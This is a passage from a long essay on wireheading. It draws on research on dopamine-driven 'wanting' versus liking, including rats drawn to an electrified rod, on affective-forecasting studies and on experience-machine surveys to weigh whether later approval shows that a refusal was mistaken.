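Other addiction researchers disagree with the theory, and some say nearly the reverse. Nora Volkow and her colleagues wrote in 2016 that addiction weakens the dopamine system and so dulls people's capacity for pleasure. Their evidence includes brain scans showing that addicted people have fewer dopamine receptors of one kind. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause this loss, as the brain compensates for a flood of dopamine, and that the same people's brains still react strongly to drug cues. They add that people don't expect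 to take drugs in a scanner, and that unfamiliar settings can suppress this reaction. For instance, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving in the middle of a long flight but begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

Other critics object that addicted people often still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say the objection arose partly from a figure in their 1993 paper that showed liking in decline. Their theory requires only that the gap between "wanting" and liking grows, which can happen if "wanting" rises while liking stays level.

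### Rats that keep going back to a painful rod

The drinkers in the ten-year study enjoyed alcohol throughout, so the gap between their "wanting" and their liking was wide but not complete. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) reports the clearest attempt, in rats, to produce "wanting" for something that gives no pleasure at all.

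The researchers used optogenetics, which switches on chosen brain cells with light. They injected a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the rats' central amygdala, a region that helps give rewards and threats their importance. They also implanted thin optical fibres so that a laser could make the infected cells fire. Control rats had the same surgery and laser, but their virus lacked that gene, so the laser did not make their cells fire.

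Each rat then spent 20 minutes a day in a chamber with a metal rod sticking out of one wall. The rod was about nine centimetres long and wrapped in live wire, which gave a mild but unpleasant shock to any rat that touched it. The rats were free to stay away from the rod. The laser was on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of it.

The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Most of them also kicked bedding towards it, as rats do with threats. The rats with working laser stimulation took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. After a shock they usually returned within seconds or minutes, hovered over the rod and sniffed it. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed it, taking shocks on the mouth and tongue.

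The shocks still seem to have hurt these rats, which startled and pulled away from each one just as the control rats did. In a separate test with an inescapable foot shock, the same laser made rats freeze *more* at the warning sound, which is hard to explain if the laser dulled pain or made everything pleasant. Warlow and her colleagues could not rule out some numbing of the mouth in the few rats that chewed the most.

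To test whether the rats would make an effort to reach the rod, the researchers put a large block across the chamber, so that a rat could not easily see the rod and had to climb over the block to get to it. All five stimulated rats climbed over, on average five times in 15 minutes, and took about three shocks each. Control rats crossed once at most and took none. The stimulated rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod.

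When the experimenters turned the laser off but left the rod electrified, the rats mostly lost their attraction to it. They went up to the rod, got a shock and almost entirely stopped chewing it. Seven of the eight rats tested approached and touched it less than half as often as the day before, and the group kicked bedding at it for the first time. Evidently they had known, in some sense, that the rod was unpleasant.

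The laser stimulation seems to have done little by itself, so the rats were probably not putting up with the shocks because they enjoyed it. The team gave rats a metal spout that switched on the laser when touched, with no rod and no shock. Of 29 rats, 22 would not work for it, including 15 of the 19 that had been through the shock-rod experiment. The rats also showed little interest in a dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shock. The laser made rats pursue whatever strong experience came with it. Other rats received it with either sugar or cocaine, and they chose the reward paired with the laser about 87% of the time and largely ignored the other.

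Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with larger groups to find out which cells were responsible. In one group the laser stimulated all types of cell in the central amygdala, and in another only cells with the D1 dopamine receptor. Both groups took about 14 shocks a day over the first three days, against fewer than two for controls. They might have taken more if the experimenters had not removed any rat that reached 20 shocks in a session. When the laser stimulated two other types of cell instead, the rats avoided the rod, as the controls did.

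On the fourth day, with the laser off, the average fell to three shocks in the first group and two in the second. On the fifth day, with the laser back on, it rose to about 11 in both. In the barrier test, rats in the first group climbed over and took a shock about 12 times in a session, rats in the second group about 10 times, and controls once or twice.

The new experiment weakens one part of the earlier result. This time about 60% of the rats in the two attracted groups worked for the laser alone, a few of them very hard. Nguyen and Berridge answer that the rest were drawn to the rod almost as strongly. Among rats with all cell types stimulated, those that ignored the laser averaged 14.5 shocks a day, and those that worked for it averaged 16.9. They also note that any rat could have had the laser without pain by sitting close to the rod and not touching it, but none did.

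Their second point is the stronger one. The comparison between rats that worked for the laser and rats that did not involves very few animals, sometimes only four in one group. In the barrier test, D1 rats that worked for the laser crossed about twice as often as those that did not, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real. Some rats may therefore have gone to the rod partly for the laser, but it is hard to see how this could explain the behaviour of the rats that had no interest in the laser.

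These rats differed from Sotala's anti-wirehead, who seeks agony itself. Sometimes a rat briefly held its paw back from the rod, as though to avoid the shock, before its fascination brought it too close. Warlow and colleagues suggest that "wanting what hurts" may differ from "wanting to be hurt", and Nguyen and Berridge likewise conclude that the rats "wanted" the rod and not the shocks.

Nobody has done this to a person, but Nguyen and Berridge mention an experiment in which volunteers felt a sample electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left them alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that delivered the shock. Several pressed it once or twice, presumably out of boredom, and one pressed it 190 times.

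### Does the separation hold in people?

The rat experiments used sugar, drugs and electric shocks, but people enjoy many other things. The most direct challenge comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues had 27 healthy people listen to music in three sessions. The listeners took levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine) before one session, risperidone (which blocks dopamine) before another, and a placebo before a third. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

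People reported more pleasure from the music on levodopa, as well as more motivation to hear or buy it, and less of both on risperidone. If dopamine affected only motivation, levodopa should not have increased their pleasure. Antoni Rodríguez-Fornells, one of the researchers, said in a University of Barcelona announcement that enjoying a piece, wanting to hear it again and being willing to pay for it all depend on dopamine. In *Musical pleasure and musical emotions*, a commentary in the same journal, Goupil and Aucouturier (2019) called the result the latest in a remarkable series on music and the brain's reward system.

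Robinson and Berridge's later review does not discuss this experiment, but they could reply in at least two ways. One is that opioids also matter to musical pleasure, so extra dopamine could increase enjoyment indirectly, by acting on a later step in the process. *Potential Effects of Music on Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* reports that naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, blunts the pleasure people get from music, and the brain scans in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* link that pleasure to the brain's own opioid system.

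The other reply is that a listener spends much of a song waiting for the chorus, so pleasure ratings made while listening may reflect anticipation as well as enjoyment. The reactions of a rat with sugar already on its tongue don't mix the two in this way. I find this reply plausible. But if anticipation is part of what makes music enjoyable, then liking and "wanting" are harder to separate for some of the pleasures people care about most than they are for sugar. Ferreri and her colleagues concluded only that dopamine may have a different or additional role in abstract pleasures.

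Experiments with more familiar rewards have not settled the matter. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) tried to replicate the rat experiments with 131 people, who took a dopamine blocker, naltrexone or a placebo. The participants squeezed a handle to improve their chances of getting chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, while sensors recorded their smiling and frowning muscles.

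Both drugs made people squeeze less hard for the milk. On the placebo, people's smiling muscles became more active for the rewards they liked more, and on naltrexone this pattern reversed. The dopamine blocker had no such effect. This matches the results in rats, with dopamine affecting effort and opioids affecting both effort and facial expressions. But the smiling result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.09), although a second analysis supported it. Neither drug changed how much people *said* they wanted or liked anything.

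Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, found another pattern. They asked 116 people to rate how much they wanted and how much they liked ordinary objects such as candles and batteries. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, which are usually associated with pleasure, yet it lowered the average rating for wanting from 4.9 to 4.5 out of 10 and did not change the rating for liking. The dopamine blocker had no clear effect on either.

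These ratings may not measure the same thing as a rat's lever pressing, since someone rating how much they want a packet of batteries is probably thinking about whether they need them. Robinson and Berridge cite other human studies in which lowering dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Still, their claim of a consensus on dopamine's role looks too confident, at least in humans.

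Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist, doubts that the distinction between wanting and liking matters much in everyday life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that genes or learning mark certain things as rewards, and that this marking makes an animal both work for those things and feel good when it gets them. Rolls argues that this is efficient because evolution does not have to specify every goal twice. He thinks wanting and liking diverge mostly when someone interferes with dopamine.

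Rolls may be right about ordinary life, where most people do enjoy most of what they pursue. But a wire in the brain is a highly artificial interference, so if Rolls is right, one should be particularly careful not to assume that wireheads enjoy what they pursue.

### Why a wirehead might not stop

Suppose a man has a wire put in his brain and then refuses to let anyone turn off the current. He might be enjoying himself enormously. He might also be much like the woman with the sore finger, with some pleasure and an urge far out of proportion to it. In principle, he could even be like the rats at the rod and get no pleasure at all. He would refuse to stop in all three cases, so his refusal does not show that he enjoys the current, let alone that his life is good.

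This weakens the second premise of the later-approval argument, that you would prefer to stay a wirehead, and the fourth, that your later preference deserves more trust because you will have had the experience by then. Experience deserves trust if it teaches the wirehead how good the current is, but he can develop a strong urge for the current without learning that. Fischman's cocaine users had plenty of experience with both buttons and were still wrong about which one they were pressing more.

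An animal can also enjoy something without pursuing it. The rats without dopamine liked sugar as much as ever but would not cross the cage for it. A wire that acted only on the hotspots for liking might leave its owner in bliss but too indifferent to recharge the battery. If pressing the button all day proved that the current was good, letting the battery run down should prove that it was not. The rats' facial reactions to sugar suggest that this inference would be mistaken. Sotala was describing what is possible when he argued that a wirehead's attitude to the current would depend on the wire's design, but laboratories have produced at least rough versions of both craving and indifference in animals.

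The research weakens the informed-preference argument less, because Wei Dai's question was about how the current *feels*. He could simply stipulate a wire that produces perfect pleasure, like the one Kaufman's imagined retirees have. But the research does remove a popular reason for expecting an informed person to accept the wire. Someone who tells a refuser "you'd understand if you felt it, look at the rats" is relying on behaviour that might have had little to do with feeling. A fully informed person would know this and would want to know whether the wire on offer produces pleasure or only wanting. The rats' behaviour doesn't show that the wire would be unpleasant either.

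The wanting that neuroscientists measure also differs from the wanting that the two arguments are about. In these experiments, "wanting" means how readily an animal approaches something, how hard it works for it, and whether it pursues cues associated with it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson distinguish this from wanting in the ordinary sense, which has a goal that a person can state, as in "I want to finish my degree". Ordinary wanting draws on beliefs about what the goal is like and how it fits with everything else the person cares about, while cue-triggered wanting can change independently of those beliefs. It rises when a smoker sees a cigarette and falls when they are on a plane, even though their opinion of smoking has not changed.

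A man who refuses wireheading is reporting an ordinary, considered want. If he felt a sudden pull towards the wire on seeing the socket, that would not prove him wrong, just as staring at a cake does not show that a dieter has decided to eat it. Similarly, when a wirehead reaches for the switch, that is evidence of incentive salience, but his considered want might be quite different, as it was for the woman who asked her family to hide the stimulator.

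The pull can also change the considered want itself. Robinson and Berridge compare it with hunger in a famine. Starving people become obsessed with food and dream about it, until they find it almost impossible to leave alone, but they still choose to eat. They say that such a compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". A wirehead might therefore say, calmly and with good reasons, that he prefers to go on, but say so only because of the pull.

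One way to check would be to ask the wirehead when the current is off. The rats began to avoid the rod as soon as the laser stopped, which suggests that their attraction depended on the stimulation and had not become a settled preference. A wirehead who still wanted to go back after the current was turned off would be more persuasive than one who was pressing the button. But drugs can leave the "wanting" system oversensitive for years after a person quits, and vividly imagining the drug can set it off. If a wire had the same lasting effect, asking him about it could trigger the "wanting" again before he answered.

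## Mistaken forecasts and status quo bias

A person can mistakenly refuse something without being wrong about any of their values. They may have misjudged how it would feel, or they may prefer their present life only because it is the one they have. If most people who refuse wireheading are making one of these mistakes, its defenders can point that out instead of relying on the approval people would give after their brains had been altered.

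### Sushi and beef

On Sotala's strict view, the reader who had avoided sushi and then came to love it was never mistaken, because tasting it changed their preferences. Another commenter on *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* gave a simpler explanation, that someone who avoids sushi expects to say "Yuck!" and turns out to be wrong.

Suppose Tom wants to eat food that tastes good and believes that sushi tastes horrible, so he does not want sushi. His desire to avoid it is instrumental and depends on a forecast of how it will taste. When he tries sushi, he learns that his forecast was wrong and no longer wants to avoid it, but he wants to eat good food as much as before. We can fairly say that he was wrong not to want sushi.

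This assumes that Tom liked sushi more or less from the start. If the first ten pieces disgusted him and the eleventh did not, his forecast was right, and eating sushi gradually changed his palate.

The committed vegetarian who found beef irresistible may have correctly predicted how good it would taste, since plenty of vegetarians admit that bacon smells wonderful. If he refused beef for the sake of the animals, then learning that it is delicious has no bearing on whether he should eat it. He was right not to want it, and that remains true even while he is eating it. The reader who invented this case distinguished it from their own experience with sushi by asking whether the act matters to the person for any reason besides pleasure. Eating beef mattered to the vegetarian for another reason, but eating sushi did not matter to the reader in that way.

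A man who avoids beef only because he assumes it is tough and greasy is in Tom's position, even if he calls himself a vegetarian. One way to tell these cases apart is to correct the forecast and see whether the person still refuses.

People refuse wireheading for both sorts of reason. Someone who thinks the pleasure would become boring within a week is relying on a forecast, as Tom was. Someone who wants to raise her children herself is more like the vegetarian. The commenter who explained the sushi case thought that people who refuse the wire generally expect, correctly, to enjoy it immensely.

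Sotala accepted that better forecasts can change instrumental wants. He said that people choosing a home underestimate how much travel time will affect their happiness and overestimate how much extra space will. Knowing this, and preferring to be happy, he might choose a different home.

### How well people predict their feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. In *Miswanting*, first published in 2000, Gilbert and Wilson (2012) gave a name to wants that rest on bad forecasts. World Wide Words' *Miswanting* explains that to miswant something is to believe mistakenly that getting it will make you happy. Many people long to win the lottery, for example, and some winners regret it. The word applies only to people who want something because they expect it to make them happy. If a woman wants the prize money to pay for her brother's operation, and he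 gets well but the money makes her miserable, she has not miswanted anything.

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) report the best-known experiments in *Immune Neglect*. In one, they asked 33 junior academics at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting or failing to get tenure (a permanent post). They then asked 47 people who had got tenure there in the previous ten years, and 20 who had not, how happy they actually were.

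| Time since the decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five years after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Up to five years after failing to get it | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Six to ten years after getting tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Six to ten years after failing to get it | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The junior academics expected tenure to make a difference of about two and a half points in the first five years. The reported difference was about half a point, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Their forecasts for the later years were about right, so they knew the disappointment would pass.

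The weakest part of this evidence is the group that had recently failed to get tenure, which had only seven people. The predictions and the results also came from different people. Gilbert and his colleagues pointed out that the academics who most dreaded failure might have worked hardest to avoid it, which would leave the unsuccessful group full of people who had never cared much.

They avoided this problem in another study by questioning the same people twice. In 1994 an experimenter stopped 57 voters as they left a polling station in Texas, where George Bush was running for governor against Ann Richards. A month after Bush won, the researchers reached 25 of them by telephone. Richards's supporters had expected their happiness to fall to 4.07 if she lost, but they now rated it at 5.33, slightly higher than on the day of the vote. They had also come to think better of Bush, who had not yet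 taken office, and had not expected to.

Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people have a "psychological immune system", a set of habits for explaining away bad news, and forget to allow for it when they predict how they will feel. A man whose fiancée leaves him, for instance, may soon decide she was never right for him. People don't need to explain away good news, so on this theory they should make larger mistakes in predicting their reactions to bad events than to good ones.

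Single students accurately predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. But students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89, while students who had recently been through one rated theirs at 5.42. Across the studies of tenure, voting and romance, the average error about bad events had an effect size of around 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. For good events it was between 0.02 and 0.12, which the researchers called "truly anemic".

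Students also sometimes make mistakes about good events. Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied Harvard students, who move into one of the university's residential houses after their first year. A lottery assigns the houses, so happier students can't choose the better ones. According to The Harvard Crimson (2010), first-year students said social life, community and roommates would matter most to their happiness. But just before they learned their assignments, they paid much more attention to the buildings. They overestimated how happy they would be in the attractive houses and how miserable they would be in the others.

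The buildings differed a great deal, so people could easily compare them and were likely to notice the differences. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this kind of mistake focalism. When football fans imagine how they will feel after their team wins a big game, they think only about the game and forget they will also have deadlines at work.

### Did the questions cause the mistakes?

Linda Levine and colleagues later argued that part of this effect comes from how psychologists ask the questions. A voter asked to predict how happy she will be "in general" after her candidate loses will be thinking about the defeat. In the Texas study, the caller a month later asked about her happiness first and only then about the election. She may have correctly predicted how she would feel about the defeat, then reported how happy she was in general.

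Gilbert and his colleagues had considered a similar objection in 1998. They answered that if people forget that they won't be thinking about the election in a month, that is itself a forecasting error. They also ran laboratory experiments that left too little time for anyone to forget. In one, experimenters told students that they had the worst of three personality types and asked them a few minutes later how they felt. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, again overestimated how long the bad feeling would last. Wilson and Gilbert also replied to Levine directly. Gilbert's list of *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)* gives the reply's title as "The impact bias is alive and well" (2013). The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or for how long an event will affect one's feelings.

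The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a mistake. If people misunderstand the question, their answers do not show that they know themselves poorly. But a person deciding whether to take a job needs to know how happy she will be on an ordinary day, when she may not think about the job's prestige. If she decides by imagining how she will feel when she does think about it, she can choose badly even if she predicts that feeling perfectly.

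Newer research on buying a house is less open to Levine's objection. Alois Stutzer and Reto Odermatt used a survey that asked people to predict how satisfied they would be with their lives in five years, and compared buyers' predictions with what they later reported. The survey asked about life as a whole, so it did not direct attention to the house. *Home ownership leads to less happiness than expected* (University of Basel, 2022) reports that buyers became more satisfied, but the improvement did not last as long as they had expected. The error came mainly from people who cared most about things like money and status.

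The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists errors in several directions. People tend to expect stronger feelings than they end up having, but they also tend to expect a given pleasure to be less intense in the future than it would be now. They overestimate how similar their future tastes will be to their present ones. So making a forecast less extreme is not enough to correct it.

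### Forecasts about the wire

Some people refuse wireheading because they expect to feel empty or trapped. The research gives them a reason to doubt this, since the best-supported forecasting error is overestimating how long one will be unhappy. According to Gilbert and his colleagues, another common source of error is that a phrase like "going blind" covers many different events, and people forget that they have imagined only one of them. "Wireheading" is at least as vague, so a person who pictures Niven's addict starving in an armchair may be wrong about what the kind on offer would be like.

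But these findings are hard to apply to a wire that works perfectly. New cars and houses disappoint people partly because they get used to them and their attention moves elsewhere. A current that acts directly on the brain's pleasure systems might not wear off in this way, and a wirehead has no other demands on their attention. People who refuse the wire because "nothing stays that good" are generalising from pleasures that depend on noticing and caring about something in the world.

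Bad forecasts might also affect what people believe about their deeper values. Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, asks what justifies our confidence in statements like "I value my best friend." A forecast could be part of the answer. A woman might know that she values her friend because she expects to be heartbroken if the friend dies. If people usually overestimate how long they will grieve, she may overestimate how much she values the friendship, but it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't value it at all. Similarly, a man who imagines being ashamed of a wireheaded life may exaggerate the shame and still be right that he would rather do something else.

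### The experience machine

Philosophers have mostly discussed refusals of this kind using a different device, the experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Scientists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while in the tank you would think it was all really happening. Nozick told readers not to worry about the people they would leave behind, because those people could plug in too.

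Nozick assumed that most people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine them to a world that other people had made up. He concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

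In a later version (1989), he made the choice permanent and added that few parents would wish their child a happy life in which the child's friends and spouse were all secretly pretending. He also asked readers who would plug in whether their first impulse had been to refuse, and whether they had talked themselves out of it by assuming that only experiences could matter.

The machine differs from the wire in two ways that affect what we can learn from surveys about it. People in the machine have false beliefs about almost everything they care about. The wire doesn't deceive anyone, since a wirehead can know that they are sitting in a chair with a current running through their brain. Wireheads also have much less to do, whereas people in the machine seem to have friends and projects. Someone who objects mainly to deception might therefore accept the wire and refuse the machine, and someone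 who would hate to be idle might do the opposite.

A survey by Kelly Inglis came closer to wireheading. It asked people to consider a machine that gave everyone pure pleasure without a simulated world, and only 5.3% thought this would be a good future.

### Surveys that change the starting point

Nozick did not check how many people shared his reaction. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) said they would not plug in. Many of them seem not to have accepted the story's terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every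 two years. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked them to ignore these.

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, may influence even people who accept the story. The same bias leads voters to favour politicians already in office and drivers to keep their old cars. In Nozick's story, reality is what everyone already has, so people might refuse the machine because they care about reality or because they dislike change.

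Felipe De Brigard tried to separate the two by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to unplug, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

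The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the large majority who stay in reality in Nozick's version with the 13% who chose it in De Brigard's. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the starting point, because the 13% would have woken up in prison. The group that heard nothing about their real lives is a better match for Nozick's story. In that group, 54% chose reality, compared with 84% of Weijers's students, and differences between the students could explain some of the gap.

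De Brigard also told people that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59% of them preferred to stay in the machine. Basil Smith, a critic of De Brigard's methods, asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question that put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71% preferred to stay. Many people evidently dislike giving up a familiar life, whether or not it is real.

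In De Brigard's version, though, the familiar life is the one in the machine, so any status quo bias favours the machine. Weijers tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. In it, a stranger called Boris finds out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Of about 80 students, 55% said the machine would be best for him.

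This is about 40 percentage points higher than the 16% who accepted Nozick's machine for themselves, but Weijers had changed several things at once. He had removed distractions from the story, asked people to choose for a stranger, and split the stranger's past between the machine and reality. That last change accounted for only about 12 of the 40 points. An earlier version of the experiment found a similar difference, with 75 of 124 students (60%) choosing the machine for a Boris who had already spent half his life in one, and 45 of 93 (48%) choosing it for a Boris who had not.

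Weijers argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. After testing his fairer scenario, Boris, he concluded that it gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to a person's well-being.

### What the refusals express

In the two groups in De Brigard's survey that did not face prison, about half were willing to leave the machine and give up the life they knew. If people cared only about keeping the life they had, almost everyone would have stayed. Some may have been curious or attracted by life in Monaco, but the people who were told nothing about their real lives were just as willing to leave. This is hard to explain unless many of them cared about living in the real world.

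They clearly cared about pleasure too, or they would not have been so reluctant to go to prison. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, thinks many people value both pleasure and reality, and that a large enough gain in pleasure can outweigh the loss of reality. On this view, the students who sent Boris back to the machine might have thought that reality was good for him but that he would be miserable in it.

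To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them (90%) said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight seemed to have ticked the wrong box or believed, despite the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. This is a flaw, but it probably doesn't invalidate the result. Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, more of them would probably have picked the machine.

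Rowland's result still doesn't show how much people care about reality. When two lives are equally pleasant, even a slight preference for the real one decides between them, just as someone who barely cares about colour will take the blue mug if it costs the same as the grey one. But hardly anyone who considers wireheading expects the two lives to be equally pleasant. The wire is tempting because it offers so much more pleasure, and people disagree about whether to choose it when the difference is that large.

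Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the device instead of the starting point. They found that 29% of people would accept a version of Nozick's machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than a tank full of electrodes, so some of the difference may come from a fear of strange technology. But the pill also lets people go on seeing the world as it is, which the machine does not. In another scenario, 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities, so most people are apparently willing to change their brains if they think they can do more as a result.

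Like the wire, the pill produces pleasure without creating a false world. But we can't conclude that half of all people would accept wireheading, because someone who takes the pill can presumably still go to work and have dinner with friends, while a wirehead is usually imagined sitting in a chair.

It can also be rational to prefer the life you already have. *Experience machine experiments*, a more recent survey, discusses Smith's suggestion that people in De Brigard's scenarios may want to keep their existing relationships, and that this may be sensible. A man who refuses to exchange his wife for a slightly more charming stranger does so because he loves her, not because of status quo bias. To show that preferring one's current life is a bias, one would have to show that the person would lose nothing they care about by changing. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) now mentions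 risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a reason for refusing the machine, and caution about an irreversible choice can be sensible too.

Matthew Silverstein offers hedonists another explanation. He argues that people want to stay in touch with reality because pleasure shapes all of our desires as they form. He could be right about how desires form even if people now want things other than pleasure. A woman who took up gardening because she enjoyed it may now care about the garden itself and want her neighbour to water it after she dies. If she refuses to exchange it for a pleasant hallucination of a garden, the fact that her desires began with pleasure does not show that she is confused about them.

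Philosophers do not seem to be much better than other people at answering questions about the experience machine. Guido Löhr found that their answers were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people had misread or resisted some part of the story. For example, one philosopher turned the machine down because his girlfriend would be sad.

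### Refusing a pleasure you expect to be superb

Suppose Ana expects the wire to feel better than anything she has ever experienced, for as long as it is switched on, and refuses it anyway. Tom refused sushi because he thought it would be nasty, but Ana already believes the wire would be wonderful, so she would learn nothing new from being told so. It is harder to say whether she can really know how good it would be without having felt it, but she has not made the ordinary mistake of expecting a pleasant thing to be unpleasant.

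She could still be wrong about the life she is choosing instead. If she refuses the wire because she is about to get tenure and expects that to make her just as happy, the findings on academics in Texas suggest that her forecast may be wrong. Her refusal doesn't depend on such a forecast if she wants to finish her research however happy it makes her.

To check for status quo bias, Ana could imagine advising a stranger who has spent ten years on the wire. The stranger can go back to it or move to a town where she would have work and friends. If Ana would advise going back, she may only be attached to whatever life a person already has. If she would advise leaving, her own refusal probably does not depend on her starting point. Bias would make Ana's reluctance weaker evidence against the wire than she had thought, but it would not prove that she should accept it.

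The same bias could affect a wirehead who wants to continue, because by then life on the wire is what he is used to. In De Brigard's survey, nearly half of the people who were told nothing about life outside the machine chose to stay in it.

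## When the changed person approves of the change

Suppose a woman once refused the wire but now has one. She enjoys the current, and after a doctor has kept it off for a week, she still says calmly that she wants it back on. The later-approval argument treats her approval as evidence that her earlier refusal was a mistake. She may be sincere, and she certainly knows more about how the current feels than she did when she refused. But if the operation would have made anyone say the same thing, her approval does not show that she was wrong to refuse.

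### The anti-wirehead

Suppose a surgeon offers to turn a man into Sotala's anti-wirehead, who is in agony and seeks more of it. The man does not want the operation, but after it he would prefer to stay that way. If his later preference deserves more trust than his refusal, then he is mistaken about what he wants, and he really wants to be in agony.

Hardly anyone would accept that a person's later approval justifies changing what they want. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala asked whether it would be okay to anti-wirehead people because they would later realise their mistake, and answered, "Probably not."

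Someone who trusts the wirehead's approval but not the anti-wirehead's has to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the wirehead feels wonderful and the anti-wirehead is in agony. That is a good reason to prefer the wirehead's life, but it is a hedonist's reason, and if pleasure is what makes her life better, her approval adds nothing to the case for it.

The case does not weaken Wei Dai's informed-preference argument. He pointed out that someone who knew how the agony felt, but whose brain was otherwise unchanged, would obviously turn it down.

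In the discussion that led to his post, Sotala had also imagined a mind that wants to be wireheaded only while the current is on. When the current is off, the later-approval argument implies that this mind is wrong not to want it on, because the mind would approve once it was on. The same argument implies that the mind is wrong not to want the current off when it is on, since it would approve of that change too.

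These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one is false. Because the argument supports both equally, it gives no reason to believe either.

Even if this mind switched back and forth a hundred times and came to know both states thoroughly, it would still prefer whichever one it was in.

### How much approval proves

Approval is often good evidence, as it was when Tom tried sushi. Suppose that before he tries it, a friend thinks there is a 0.3 probability that sushi would satisfy Tom's current desire to eat food that tastes good. If it would, the probability that he asks for more is 0.9. If it would not, the probability is 0.1, because he might ask out of politeness. Tom takes a bite and asks for more.

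To work out what his friend should now think, imagine 1,000 people like Tom. Sushi suits 300 of them, and 270 of those ask for more. It does not suit the other 700, but 70 of them ask anyway. Of the 340 people who ask for more, 270 really do like sushi, which is about 79%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

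Now suppose the probability that the wire would serve what Ana now wants is 0.3. The operation makes people ask for more current with probability 0.99, whether or not the wire serves what they wanted beforehand. Of 1,000 people like Ana, the wire suits 300, of whom 297 ask for more, and does not suit 700, of whom 693 ask for more. So 297 of the 990 requests, or 30%, come from people the wire suits. Ana's request therefore leaves the probability at 0.3, however strongly she makes it.

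Tom's request is evidence that he likes sushi, because people who like it are nine times as likely to ask for more as people who don't. In Ana's situation both groups are equally likely to ask, so her request isn't evidence either way. Experimenters have come fairly close to Ana's case in rats, which were attracted to an electrified rod when a laser was on and lost the attraction when it was off.

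A real device might fall somewhere in between. Suppose people approve of it with probability 0.99 if it serves what they wanted and 0.9 if it does not. Approval then raises the probability that it serves what they wanted only from 0.3 to about 0.32. But a complaint lowers that probability to about 0.04, because people are ten times as likely to complain if the device does not serve what they wanted. When the woman with the stimulator sometimes begged her family to hide it, her begging may therefore have been stronger evidence about what she wanted than all the hours she spent turning the dial.

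A defender of the later-approval argument could object that the example is about what Ana *now* wants, whereas the argument is about what she *really* wants, which her later approval helps determine. But the same reply would imply that the anti-wirehead had really wanted agony.

### Patients who liked the change

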